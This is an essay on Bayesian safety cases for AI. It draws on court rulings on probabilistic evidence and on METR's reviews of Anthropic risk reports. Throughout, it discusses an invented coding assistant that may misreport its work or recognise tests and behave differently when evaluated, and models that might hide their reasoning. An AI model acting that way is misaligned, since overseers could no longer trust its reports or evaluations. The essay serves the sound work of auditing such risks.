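The coding assistant example supports this advice. The probability of the claim falls from 97% to 84% as the chance of evaluation awareness rises from 5% to 50%. Throughout that range, 300 more clean transcripts would raise the probability of the claim, and 400 more clean tests of the same kind would lower it slightly. The developer can therefore decide what to do next without knowing the exact probability.

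### The case for stating a number

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. But verbal estimates can mislead people as well as numerical ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. When officials planned the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, they read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on risk figures that were far too reassuring, while engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would perform in the cold.

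The strongest argument for numbers comes from Bozza and colleagues, who argue that people can challenge a stated figure. If a judge puts a hypothesis at 10%, she considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The parties can then argue for fewer or more red balls, which they can't do with a judge's private impression. Similarly, an auditor can dispute a 20% chance of evaluation awareness, but has little to dispute if the safety case calls the risk "limited".

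Bozza and colleagues are too optimistic about how often the choice of prior will stop mattering. It may not matter when DNA evidence is strong, but it does with the assistant's ratio of 9.6. They are still right to test this by varying the prior and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the evidence is not yet strong enough to settle the matter.

Readers may also trust a number more than it deserves. Graydon and Holloway warn that this can make a calculation of unknown quality more dangerous than a verbal assessment of equally unknown quality. The best protection is to put the inputs next to the result and to avoid giving a percentage alone in the summary, which may be all that an executive reads.

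### Words, ranges, bounds and break-even values

Words suit claims that nobody could defend a number for, such as claims about untested situations. Where there is a number, a fixed verbal scale keeps the wording consistent, but a small change in the number can change the wording. On the Netherlands Forensic Institute's scale, a ratio of 9.6 means the findings are "slightly more likely" if the claim is true. If the chance of evaluation awareness were 18% instead of 20%, they would be "more likely".

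A range is better when people disagree about one or two inputs and the author can say by how much. For the assistant, the author might write that the probability of the claim is "84% to 97%, at even prior odds, if the chance of evaluation awareness is between 5% and 50%". Without the conditions, a reader could mistake the range for a statistical confidence interval and would not know that a different prior could move the probability well outside it.

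An author who cannot estimate an input may still be able to give a bound. Suppose she knows nothing about the chance of evaluation awareness. At worst, the two test suites provide no evidence, and the claim has a probability of 79% from even prior odds and the transcripts alone. The probability is therefore at least 79% whatever the chance of awareness, provided that awareness is no more likely under the rival than under the claim. If it were more likely under the rival, the clean tests could count against the assistant, and the bound would fail.

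A break-even value is useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the company will deploy the assistant only if the claim has a probability of at least 95%. At even prior odds, the chance of evaluation awareness must then be below about 9%. If that chance is 20%, the prior odds must be at least 2 to 1 in favour of the claim. The author doesn't have to persuade anyone that 20% is right, because auditors can compare their own estimates with the break-even value. At even prior odds, an auditor who thinks the chance is 15% can see that the assistant falls short, and one who thinks it is 5% can be asked for her evidence.

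## What courts and forensic laboratories have accepted

Courts have generally accepted a likelihood ratio for a single piece of forensic evidence, but not an expert's calculation of the probability of guilt from all the evidence in a case. The Netherlands has the clearest record because Dutch courts have ruled on both.

### Likelihood ratios for single items

Most European forensic scientists, including those at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, now accept likelihood ratios. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes a European reporting guideline that allows "only a likelihood ratio based approach" for evaluating findings. Examiners may report a number or a phrase, but they must work out the ratio first and choose any phrase to fit it. The guideline excludes p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be under one hypothesis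 but not how probable it would be under a rival.

Dutch courts have raised few objections to the institute's method. In February 2015, a district court in Limburg called it generally accepted, and in 2017 one in East Brabant said that its use on DNA had long been standard practice.

*Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) says that lawyers still confuse accepting an expert's likelihood ratio with using Bayes' theorem to reach the verdict, and that statisticians' language encourages the confusion. It also acknowledges that courts are right to be wary of "a false air of authority", since a ratio usually depends on many assumptions, some of them very poorly supported.

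### Dutch rulings on whole cases

In a whole-case analysis, an expert estimates the prior odds of guilt, assigns a likelihood ratio to every important piece of evidence, and calculates a final probability. Mackor thinks the Netherlands may be the only country whose courts have ruled on such analyses.

The first ruling concerned the Breda Six, who were young when they were convicted of murdering a woman in her son's restaurant in 1993. When an appeal court reviewed the case, the prosecution submitted an analysis by Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist. The table gives this ruling and the main later ones.

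| Court and date | Analysis | Decision and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague Court of Appeal, October 2015 | Alkemade, for the prosecution | Disregarded it. Scientists did not agree that the method was reliable in complex cases, where findings may depend on each other. Experts also disagreed about which findings to include and how to set the probabilities. |
| Zeeland-West-Brabant District Court, May 2016 | Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, for the defence | Disregarded it. The result depended heavily on how Derksen had selected and weighed the evidence, and the court did both differently. Guilt was a question for the judge and did not lend itself to probability theory. |
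| 's-Hertogenbosch Court of Appeal, May 2017 | Alkemade, proposed by the prosecution | Refused to appoint him. The method was controversial in complex cases and its reliability uncertain. |
| 's-Hertogenbosch Court of Appeal, February 2018 | Derksen again, on appeal | Disregarded it. His selection of facts was arbitrary. The method assumed independent evidence, used subjective inputs and created an appearance of objectivity. |
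| 's-Hertogenbosch Court of Appeal, November 2020 | The Netherlands Forensic Institute, on forensic evidence only | Accepted it. Forensic institutes agreed on the method for forensic evidence, and the objections concerned whole cases. |

By 2019, Meester had counted at least five whole-case reports, and the courts had dismissed all of them. The Dutch Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In 2020 and 2021, it disposed of two appeals that questioned Bayesian methods, without discussing the methods.

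Some of the reports had serious faults. Prakken and Meester (2017), in *Bayesiaanse analyses van complexe strafzaken door deskundigen*, discuss Alkemade's analysis of fifteen fires in the village of Oosterland. The 's-Hertogenbosch court, which had asked Prakken to check the analysis as an expert, also set it aside. Alkemade judged that two suspects were 200 times as likely to be friends if both were serial arsonists as if neither was. But he had already taken into account that the police suspected one of them of earlier fires and that a court had convicted the other of later ones. Two people with that much in common might well be friends even if they had nothing to do with these fires, so 200 was far too high.

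In the Breda case, Alkemade's guilt hypothesis was that at least some of the six defendants had been involved. That could be true even if any particular defendant was innocent, so the court could not have used a high probability for it to decide whom to convict.

### Which of the courts' reasons hold up

Mackor agrees with the courts' decisions on whole-case reports but not with much of their reasoning. She argues that the 2018 court was wrong to say that Bayesian methods assume that pieces of evidence are independent. Only a simplified version assumes this, and the ability to handle dependence is one of the method's strengths. The criticism would have been fair against Alkemade, though, since Prakken and Meester report that he used the simplified version.

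Mackor also thinks the courts confused the method with its application. Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which follows from the axioms of probability, but it is doubtful whether two analysts would choose the same hypotheses, evidence and dependencies for the same case. If they would not, a court that adopts one analyst's answer has let that analyst decide the case. Mackor upholds this objection, and would do so even if one expert knew about everything from blood traces to witness psychology, because that expert would be doing the judge's job.

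She answers the complaint about subjective inputs by saying that a personal probability can rest on scientific information, and that other people can challenge it more easily than judges' usual way of weighing evidence. She concedes more to the complaint about the appearance of objectivity, and Meester thinks the courts were right about it. In one case he worked on, the probabilities contradicted each other. He illustrates this with an event that is given a probability of 20% overall, 80% if something else is true and 50% if it is not. These can't all be right, because the overall figure has to lie between 50% and 80%. A safety case could contain the same mistake if it took an overall rate of test recognition from one study and conditional rates from another.

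The 2018 court also doubted whether degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. Meester gives an example that supports this doubt. Two people were in a car that crashed, and nobody knows who was driving. We may have no grounds to believe it was the first person and none to believe it was the second, yet the two probabilities must still add up to 100%. Other theories of belief do not require this, but the court did not say which one it preferred.

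Prakken and Meester describe what a reliable analysis of a whole case would require. Specialists in each type of evidence would work with an expert in Bayesian methods and label their guesses as guesses, and at least two teams would analyse the case separately. They think this is very hard to arrange in practice. They also warn that either side can pad an analysis with weak evidence. For example, a defence lawyer could point out that the accused's diary doesn't mention the crime. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 each multiply to about 14, which is more than the coding assistant's tests and transcripts provide together.

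### Three English cases

English judges have been less welcoming. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the only evidence against Denis Adams, who was accused of rape, was a DNA match that a prosecution expert said would occur by chance once in 200 million. According to Open University's *Bayesian fundamentalism*, the victim had said her attacker was 20 to 25, but Adams was 37 and had an alibi, and she did not pick him out in a line-up. A defence expert proposed that the jurors assign a number to every item of evidence and combine the numbers.

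An invented calculation shows why the defence would want this. Suppose that 200,000 men could have committed the rape, and that the alibi and the failed identification are together 20 times as probable if Adams is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds of guilt are then 200 million divided by 4 million (200,000 × 20), or 50 to 1. A juror who remembered only "1 in 200 million" would probably feel much surer than that.

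The Court of Appeal was sceptical, and asked how twelve jurors who disagreed about the strength of the evidence could produce a single answer, except by taking an average that reflected nobody's view. Juries do face this difficulty, but safety assessors don't, because they can report separate answers and explain why they differ.

In *Regina v T* (2010), a shoe-mark examiner testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the defendant's trainers had made the marks. According to *If shoe fits you must not calculate it* (2012), he had roughly estimated the likelihood ratio and taken the word "moderate" from a table, where it stood for ratios of 10 to 100. He mentioned neither the estimate nor the table in his three reports or his testimony.

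The court held that examiners should not call such opinions "scientific" and should use likelihood ratios only "where there is a firm statistical base". It was worried about the data because the forensic service's database held 8,122 shoes, while shops sold some 42 million a year, and sole patterns change quickly. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* replies that the framework is a form of logic and works without a database. That is correct, but an examiner without good data should give a wide range and explain where it comes from. The court was surely right that the examiner in this case should have disclosed how he reached his opinion.

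A developer may replace its AI model within months, and error rates from the old model may then be out of date. In this respect, AI test results are more like shoe statistics than DNA, since a person's DNA stays the same.

The third case, *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), was a civil claim about a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge thought it unlikely that an experienced electrician had dropped a cigarette end into waste paper. But he thought a fault in a live cable was much less likely, and he had ruled out every other cause, so he found that the cigarette was the probable cause.

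On appeal, the council argued that when the list of possible causes is closed, a court should give each a percentage and see whether one exceeds 50%. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". HSF Kramer's *The burden of proof and competing theories on causation* (2013) reports that he held that percentages can describe the chance of a future event but not of a past one. Critics responding to Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* thought he had failed to understand that probability can also measure uncertainty about what has already happened. Their argument is stronger, since a doctor can sensibly put a 70% chance on one cause of a patient's illness even though that cause is in the past.

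Toulson had a stronger point when he warned that elimination may reveal only the "least unlikely" cause. His example was the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas. The trial judge rejected the insurers' explanation and accepted the owners' theory that a submarine had hit the ship, although he found it extremely improbable. The House of Lords held that he should have found the owners' case not proved. An assessor also needs to be able to find a claim not proved, since the claim about the coding assistant and its stated rival could both be false.

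### An acceptance in Ontario

A Canadian court relied on a Bayesian analysis in *Goodman v. Viljoen*, which Slaw's *If the Mouse Roared, Then the Court Whimpered* discusses. Premature twins developed cerebral palsy after a doctor negligently failed to ensure that their mother received a full course of steroids before the birth. In pooled clinical trials, 20 babies whose mothers had received steroids had cerebral palsy, compared with 28 whose mothers had not. The trials suggested that steroids cut the risk by 40%, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The family's statistician therefore used a Bayesian analysis to estimate the probability that steroids reduced the risk at all. The trial judge preferred his evidence to the defence statistician's, and in 2012 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld her decision by two to one.

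Even if steroids certainly help in general, they might not have helped these twins. If they prevent 40 of every 100 cases, the chance that they would have prevented any particular case is about 40%, which falls short of "more likely than not". To reach that standard, the trial judge relied on medical opinion that steroids would also have made other cases milder. The dissenting judge objected that the clinical trials had not compared how severe the babies' disabilities were, and that nobody had quantified this extra effect. His objection is persuasive because the figures supported only the general claim that steroids help, and evidence for a general claim often needs another step before it supports a particular one.

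Slaw criticises both courts for failing to explain why a Bayesian analysis was legally acceptable. The case also doesn't set a precedent for calculating a whole verdict, because the statistician analysed one body of data and the judge combined the statistician's opinion with the other evidence in the ordinary way.

### Why Bayes has had little effect on legal practice

In a 2016 review, Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and Daniel Berger judged the impact of Bayes on legal practice "minimal" outside paternity cases, as Science News reports in *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial*. They blame lawyers' misconceptions about Bayes' theorem, and experts' overreliance on the likelihood ratio and failure to adopt modern software. The ratio is easy to calculate for one item of evidence that bears directly on one hypothesis. But most real evidence has several parts that depend on each other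 and bear on several hypotheses, and they argue that experts need a Bayesian network to analyze it.

The Dutch cases only partly support them. Judges accepted the simple ratios and rejected the more ambitious analyses, but one would expect the reverse if simplicity were the obstacle. However, Alkemade calculated by hand and left out the dependencies, so those courts never saw a good network.

Judges also have trouble with the simple ratios. In 2012, Jan de Keijser and Henk Elffers published an experiment on how well judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals understood expert reports. Mackor cites it as evidence that judges regularly misunderstand such reports.

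Prakken and Meester give an example of the prosecutor's fallacy from a 2014 Dutch judgment. An expert had estimated that 1 in 5,000 Dutch cars would have tyres matching the tracks at a crime scene. The court restated this as a 1 in 5,000 chance that some other car had made the tracks, and concluded that the suspect's car had very probably made them. But if 5 million cars could have made the tracks, about 1,000 would match. Based on the match alone, the chance that the suspect's car made the tracks would be about 1 in 1,000. Even with other evidence that had a likelihood ratio of 500, the chance would be about one in three.

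Doctors have a similar dispute. In *Child Abuse, Misdiagnosed by an Expertise Center*, van Gemert and colleagues argue that nobody should apply Bayes' theorem to suspected child abuse, partly because the doctors, child protection workers and judges involved have little idea what it means. The *Comment on van Gemert et al* rejects a ban but agrees that the theorem is hard for non-statisticians, and proposes training.

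Supporters of Bayesian networks compare the software to a pocket calculator, which people trust without checking how it works out the answer. Prakken and Meester reply that a judge must still check the network's structure, and that by 2017 nobody had tested whether lawyers could understand one. Readers of a safety case also need to understand the network's structure, because an executive who can't say what a missing arrow means has no good reason to trust the final percentage.

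### The philosophical case against mathematical proof

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, made the classic case against mathematical proof in his 1971 article "Trial by Mathematics". He feared that a precise figure for one item of evidence would overwhelm the items that nobody could measure. He also thought that asking jurors to state a probability of guilt at the outset was hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. He further objected that a court that set its standard of proof at, say, 95% would be announcing that it was willing to convict some innocent people.

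Russell Brown, a Canadian law professor quoted in Slaw, doubts that jurors could put numbers on some of the judgments they make. When a witness smiles while describing an accident, for example, the jurors must decide whether it was a smile or a smirk, and then what it meant.

The blue bus thought experiment raises a separate concern, fairness. A bus injures someone at night, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that one company runs most of the buses in town. The company is more likely than not to be responsible, but many people feel that a court should not make it pay on that basis. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015), which defends a Bayesian approach to the problem, stresses that Bayesian reasoning is not a method for deciding guilt or innocence. This answers the concern only by leaving the hardest part of the decision to some other method.

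Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American evidence scholars, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem undermines mathematical models of evidence, because the mathematics does not determine which class to use. They think people do and should judge evidence by asking which explanation accounts for it best. The philosopher James Franklin replies that data mining methods can help identify the features that matter for a prediction, and so the right class. He also argues that evidence can support a hypothesis as a matter of logic even when numbers are of no use.

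Mackor's more practical reply to the sceptics is that judges have to assess probabilities anyway, and they find it hard to combine several pieces of evidence by intuition. Using numbers lets them see what their own estimates imply. Christian Dahlman, who analysed the Simonshaven case, similarly describes networks as models of our reasoning about the world. Dahlman had estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times as likely if the defendant was guilty. Meester, who is unconvinced, asks why he chose 5 and not 2 or 25, and argues that a number given without a reason reveals nothing about anyone's reasoning.

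Much of this debate matters less for AI. Software has no right to a presumption of innocence, and engineers in other industries already state how many failures they will tolerate. We can also fairly judge a new version of an assistant partly by the record of earlier versions, though it might not be fair to judge a husband by how often other husbands kill their wives. But Tribe's fear about precise figures applies fully. The coding assistant's 1,000 tests produce an exact count, while the risk that it will behave differently under unfamiliar pressure has no number and is easy to forget.

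### A rough network as a check on the verdict

Mackor and her colleagues are studying a more modest use of networks. Judges would first reach a provisional verdict in the ordinary way. They would then build a rough network in private, with help from the court's forensic adviser, and compare its result with their verdict. If the two disagreed, the judges would check both for mistakes.

The judges would choose the hypotheses and weigh the evidence themselves, so no outside expert would replace them. Mackor expects most of the benefit to come from building the network together. For example, to decide whether to draw an arrow between two witnesses, judges must ask whether the witnesses talked to each other. Her group also plans a checklist of such questions, and *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (2026) proposes one.

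Marjan Sjerps, a statistician at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, sees value in an even rougher check, known as "Bayes on a beer mat". Judges note the most important evidence, roughly estimate its combined strength, and see whether their decision looks reasonable. For the coding assistant, the safety board might start with even odds and multiply them by about 2.5 for the two test suites together and about 4 for the transcripts, giving odds of roughly 10 to 1. If the board had already concluded that the claim was practically certain, its members should find out why. They may have counted the two suites as independent, or never considered that the model might recognise tests.

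A network can also show which evidence is missing. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* describes a criminal appeal in which an expert had compared sounds, and the two sides disagreed about whether scraping or rubbing had caused one of them. The expert found a similarity but did not say how often different activities produce similar sounds. Depending on that frequency, the similarity could support either side. The network could not settle the dispute, but it showed the need for an experiment to measure the frequency.

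Nobody yet knows whether judges have the time or skill to build a sound network, or how much the adviser would influence them. A check made after the decision can also simply confirm it, since people who know which answer they want can adjust the inputs until they get it. A safety board could reduce this risk by getting the numbers from someone who doesn't know its provisional decision.

### Who plays the judge for an AI system

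When a developer writes its own safety case, sets the prior odds and decides whether to deploy, it acts as party, expert and judge. The objection Mackor upholds is therefore stronger here than in the Dutch cases, where a court could refuse to use the report. The remedy is to divide the work as the Dutch do. The developer's specialists would report likelihood ratios and explain which results depend on each other. A regulator or independent board with the power to refuse deployment would choose the rival explanations, the prior odds and the threshold. If nobody outside the development team has that power, a percentage for the whole case mainly shows how confident the team is.

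Some of the courts' other objections apply less strongly to AI safety cases because developers can repeat tests. Toulson's rule against percentages for past events does not apply to a claim about how an assistant will behave next month. A lawyer has to guess how reliable a witness was on one evening, but a developer can plant misreports and measure how many its graders catch. In *Goodman v. Viljoen*, researchers could not run new trials because withholding steroids from mothers would have been unethical. A developer can usually run the missing experiment, and an auditor can ask for the reason if it hasn't.

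Repeating tests does not help assessors choose the hypotheses, evidence and arrows. Two assessors could agree on every measured rate for the coding assistant and still disagree about whether to include a rival rate of 1 in 300, or whether a model that recognises tests is also more likely to misreport in real use. Tests also cannot show how the assistant would behave in situations that nobody knows how to reproduce.

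For the coding assistant, this record supports publishing likelihood ratios for the two test suites together and for the transcripts, with a small network to show what they have in common. It does not support publishing a single probability that the assistant is safe to use, because that figure would also have to account for the company's other checks and later changes to the model, and the safety case has no evidence yet about either.

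## Auditing the finished case

An outside reviewer of the coding assistant's safety case would receive a claim, its rival claims, a chart, a few likelihood ratios and a small network. She should check the claim before the chart and the chart before the network, because a careful calculation is useless if the claim is badly worded. Then she should have someone else rebuild part of the work, and she should look for doubts the author missed.

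Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provide real examples of most of these steps. Since 2025, METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic calls them risk reports, but they are much like safety cases, with numbered claims and evidence for each.

### Read the claim against its rivals

The reviewer should ask what observation would make the claim false. In a 2025 report, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests specifying how complex by stating the length of task on which the model would fail to hide its reasoning. Without such a limit, a developer can dismiss any counterexample as too simple to count.

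METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later model Opus 4.6, similarly objects that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals. In the terms used for the coding assistant, Anthropic's claim had no rival rate.

Sometimes a safety case omits a rival hypothesis entirely. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, so the risk from automated research was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that a model might do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. This could speed up AI progress enormously, and evidence against full automation does nothing to rule out that possibility.

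### Look for missing steps in the chart

The reviewer should write down the generalisation behind each arrow on the chart, if the author has not, and decide whether she believes it. The February report treated AI research as an "early proxy" for dangerous research in other fields, on the assumption that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate research in those fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

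The reviewer should also compare the strength of each claim with the strength of its supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The report supports this with four sub-claims, which concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used, and alignment tests. Each sub-claim rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger wording if they have different weaknesses, but less so if one hidden fault could make several of them wrong. The reviewer should therefore look for the argument that combines them.

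Finally, she should follow a few branches of the argument down to the raw evidence. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that five had first answered differently. Anthropic had followed up with those five, and one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form was "<50% chance", so even sixteen such answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

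### Test the network

In August 2026, van Leeuwen and Hampson tried three checks on a network representing a real case. A man with a gun and a covered face had robbed a supermarket in the Dutch village of Nieuw-Dordrecht in 2021. An appeal court convicted the defendant on a large number of facts, many of them weak on their own. The network has 67 arrows and 51 variables, of which 23 are items of evidence, 13 are hypotheses and 15 concern reliability.

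They began with the likelihood ratio for each item of evidence. They set guilt to true and then to false, and each time read off the probability of every item. The table gives some of the results.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for guilt | As the modellers expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone signal at the defendant's work | 0.23 | Yes |
| A witness saw a neck tattoo, which the defendant lacks | 0.96 | No |
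| Six items about the gun, combined | 1 | No |
| Make of car | 7 | Yes |
| Specific features of the car | 12 | Yes |
| Another witness's testimony about the car | 14 | Yes |
| Gait | 90 | Yes |
| A witness identified her former partner | 141 | No |

The gun had a ratio of 1, so it had no effect on the verdict, although the defendant owned a similar one and witnesses had described the robber's as a different colour. The tattoo also had little effect, although the defendant was innocent if the witness was right about it. The strongest item was doubtful because the witness had at first recognised only the robber's accent, and recognised him as her former partner after she heard who the defendant was.

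For the second check, they added the evidence in roughly the order it emerged and tracked the probability of guilt. It started at 0.0001, based on a rough count of gun-owning men in the area. The early testimony left it below 0.01, the gait evidence raised it to 0.32, and the rest of the prosecution's evidence raised it to 0.94. The defence's evidence lowered it to 0.78. The doubtful identification then raised it to 0.998, so a near-certain verdict in this network depended on the item they trusted least.

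The running total also showed dependence between items that could not be seen from their individual ratios. Whichever item about the car was added first had most of the effect. The make of the car raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.87, but the other two car items then raised it only to 0.89. Their individual ratios of 12 and 14 would multiply the odds by 168 if the items were independent, but in the network they multiplied the odds by about 1.2.

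The last check is how the conclusion would change with evidence that might have turned up but didn't. Van Leeuwen and Hampson left out the gun and calculated the probability of guilt for all 65,536 combinations of the other 16 items. With fewer than six items against the defendant, guilt was always very improbable. With 14 or more, its probability was always above 80%. In between, the choice of items mattered more than their number. Thirteen items could leave the probability as low as 20%, yet either of two particular sets of six guaranteed at least 50%, whatever the other ten showed. Neither set included the car. The modellers thought this guarantee was wrong, because a car that did not match and an undisputed tattoo ought to have outweighed those six items.

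All three checks compare the network with its makers' intuition, not with the truth. Where the two disagreed, van Leeuwen and Hampson sided with their intuition, but they acknowledge that it might have been wrong. The network at least calculates correctly from its own numbers, which people often fail to do when they judge probabilities by intuition. An auditor can make the comparison fairer by writing down the ratios she expects before she looks at the author's.

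### The same checks on the coding assistant

The invented coding assistant has only three items of evidence, so an auditor can run all three checks in an afternoon. The single ratios are 3.2 for suite A, 3.4 for suite B and 3.9 for the transcripts. The running probability of the claim starts at 50%, rises to 76% with suite A, falls to 71% with suite B and rises to 91% with the transcripts. Suite B supports the claim on its own but lowers its probability when added after suite A, which shows that the two suites are dependent.

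The full set of combinations is more surprising. "Not clean" means at least one misreport.

| Suite A | Suite B | Transcripts | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 91% |
| Clean | Not clean | Clean | 99.7% |
| Not clean | Clean | Clean | 98% |
| Not clean | Not clean | Clean | 37% |
| Clean | Clean | Not clean | 31% |
| Clean | Not clean | Not clean | 93% |
| Not clean | Clean | Not clean | 75% |
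| Not clean | Not clean | Not clean | 3% |

This network gives a result that no sensible safety board would accept: an assistant that misreported both in suite B and in real use is more likely to fit the claim than one with a perfect record. The result follows from the assumption that a model that recognises tests never misreports in them, which means a single misreport in a test rules out recognition.

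Suppose instead that such a model misreports on 1 in 1,000 of the tests it recognises. The probability is then 95% given the perfect record and 46% given the odd combination, which is much more reasonable. Suite B no longer lowers the probability, but it barely raises it either. A sensitivity analysis of the 20% chance of recognition would not have exposed this fault, because it was in a different assumption.

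### Test the method on cases with known answers

A stronger test would compare a network's answer with the truth, which is rarely possible for real crimes. In a simulated crime, the programmer knows who did it and how often each clue appears. In research since her master's degree, Van Leeuwen has tested the standard building blocks of legal networks against such artificial data.

AI assessors could do something similar. A developer could train several assistants to misreport at different rates and give the test results to an assessor who doesn't know the rates. In a related exercise at Anthropic, auditors looked for bad behaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors found it, but METR was not very reassured, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The planted faults in such a test have to be as subtle as the ones people worry about.

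### Have a second analyst rebuild part of it

Hampson and van Leeuwen each modelled the robbery case alone before they built the network together. Their 2025 study, *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, describes how an outside expert chose the verdict so that neither of them would know it beforehand. Each drew a network, then filled in the probabilities and revised the drawing.

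One network had 24 variables and 25 arrows and took about three hours to build. The other had 52 variables and 56 arrows and took nine and a half hours. A size limit in the free edition of the software explains part of the difference. The modellers also followed different methods, one based on standard idioms and the other on the sequence of events.

Both thought that their network followed the court's logic but left out some of the evidence, and both found gaps in the evidence about the car and the gun. But only one noticed that the defendant's phone might have been near the crime scene because he lived nearby. The other saw no plausible alternative that the court had ignored. Like the Kercher teams' diagrams, the study shows that two careful people can model the same case differently. It doesn't show whether they would reach the same answer, because the two did not compare their probabilities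 of guilt.

Adding probabilities changed both modellers' diagrams. One modeller kept 19 of 23 variables and the other kept 34 of 52. One of them realised that the network needed another variable while she was discussing the probability that the robber's gun was gold. Each also renamed about a quarter of the variables to make their meaning clearer. These changes are a good reason to ask the second analyst for probabilities as well as a diagram, and to ask the author for written definitions.

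For the coding assistant, the second analyst should get the claim, the rival and the raw results, but not the author's chart. She only needs to rebuild the branch on how often the assistant misreports. If she arrives at a total ratio of 8 where the author had 9.6, few decisions would change. If she arrives at 42, she has probably treated the two test suites as independent, and she and the author can settle that quickly.

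### Search for defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step of the argument. The three types match the moves Wigmore said an opponent could make.

| Type | What it attacks | Wigmore's move | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Rival fact | Users' logs contain misreports |
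| Undermining | The evidence | Denial | The graders missed some misreports |
| Undercutting | The inference | Explaining away | The model recognised the tests |

In eliminative argumentation, an author builds the whole case around such doubts. She states a claim, lists the reasons it might be false, and gives evidence against each one. Then she looks for doubts about that evidence and her own inferences, and continues until no branch has a doubt worth pursuing.

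The engineers who developed the method, among them John Goodenough and Charles Weinstock, drew on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that proof in court does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. On his account, a claim gains support by surviving tests that could have eliminated it, and a case with several elements is as well supported as its weakest element. Under the ordinary rules, ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true. Cohen's approach avoids this problem by giving up probabilities, so a safety board can't use it to estimate how often to expect a failure.

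Goodenough and Weinstock express confidence as a count, such as eight doubts eliminated out of ten. An author can inflate this count by adding doubts that are easy to eliminate. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a record for each doubt that gives its severity, the assumptions behind it, and the reasons for raising or dismissing it. The reasons matter most for dismissed doubts, since an auditor can otherwise see only that the author dismissed them, not why.

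An auditor can look for doubts using the list in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which is drawn from published safety cases, though its usefulness to reviewers is still untested. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws. They would rank doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a case gains claims and evidence as its author deals with doubts. If an audit leaves the chart unchanged, it was therefore probably not a serious audit.

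### What METR could see and what changed

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams and some sample test data. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions might depend on. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic at first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

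METR also wanted to test the answers on employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication. Over the whole process, its list of objections shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant ones to 9 minor and 3 significant.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report was similar. METR asked more than two dozen questions and withdrew two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the report. It kept its main objection, that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

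METR accepted the conclusion of the February report on automated research because of its own tests and months of public use, but it rejected the report's evidence. Auditors should likewise judge a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. A claim can be true even though the safety case for it is poor, and the next model's developer may reuse the same argument when the claim has become false.

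METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement in both the pilot and the early 2026 reviews, and Anthropic could veto publication of the latter. Anthropic still had that right when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report, without access to other internal material, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

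The arrangement changed in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

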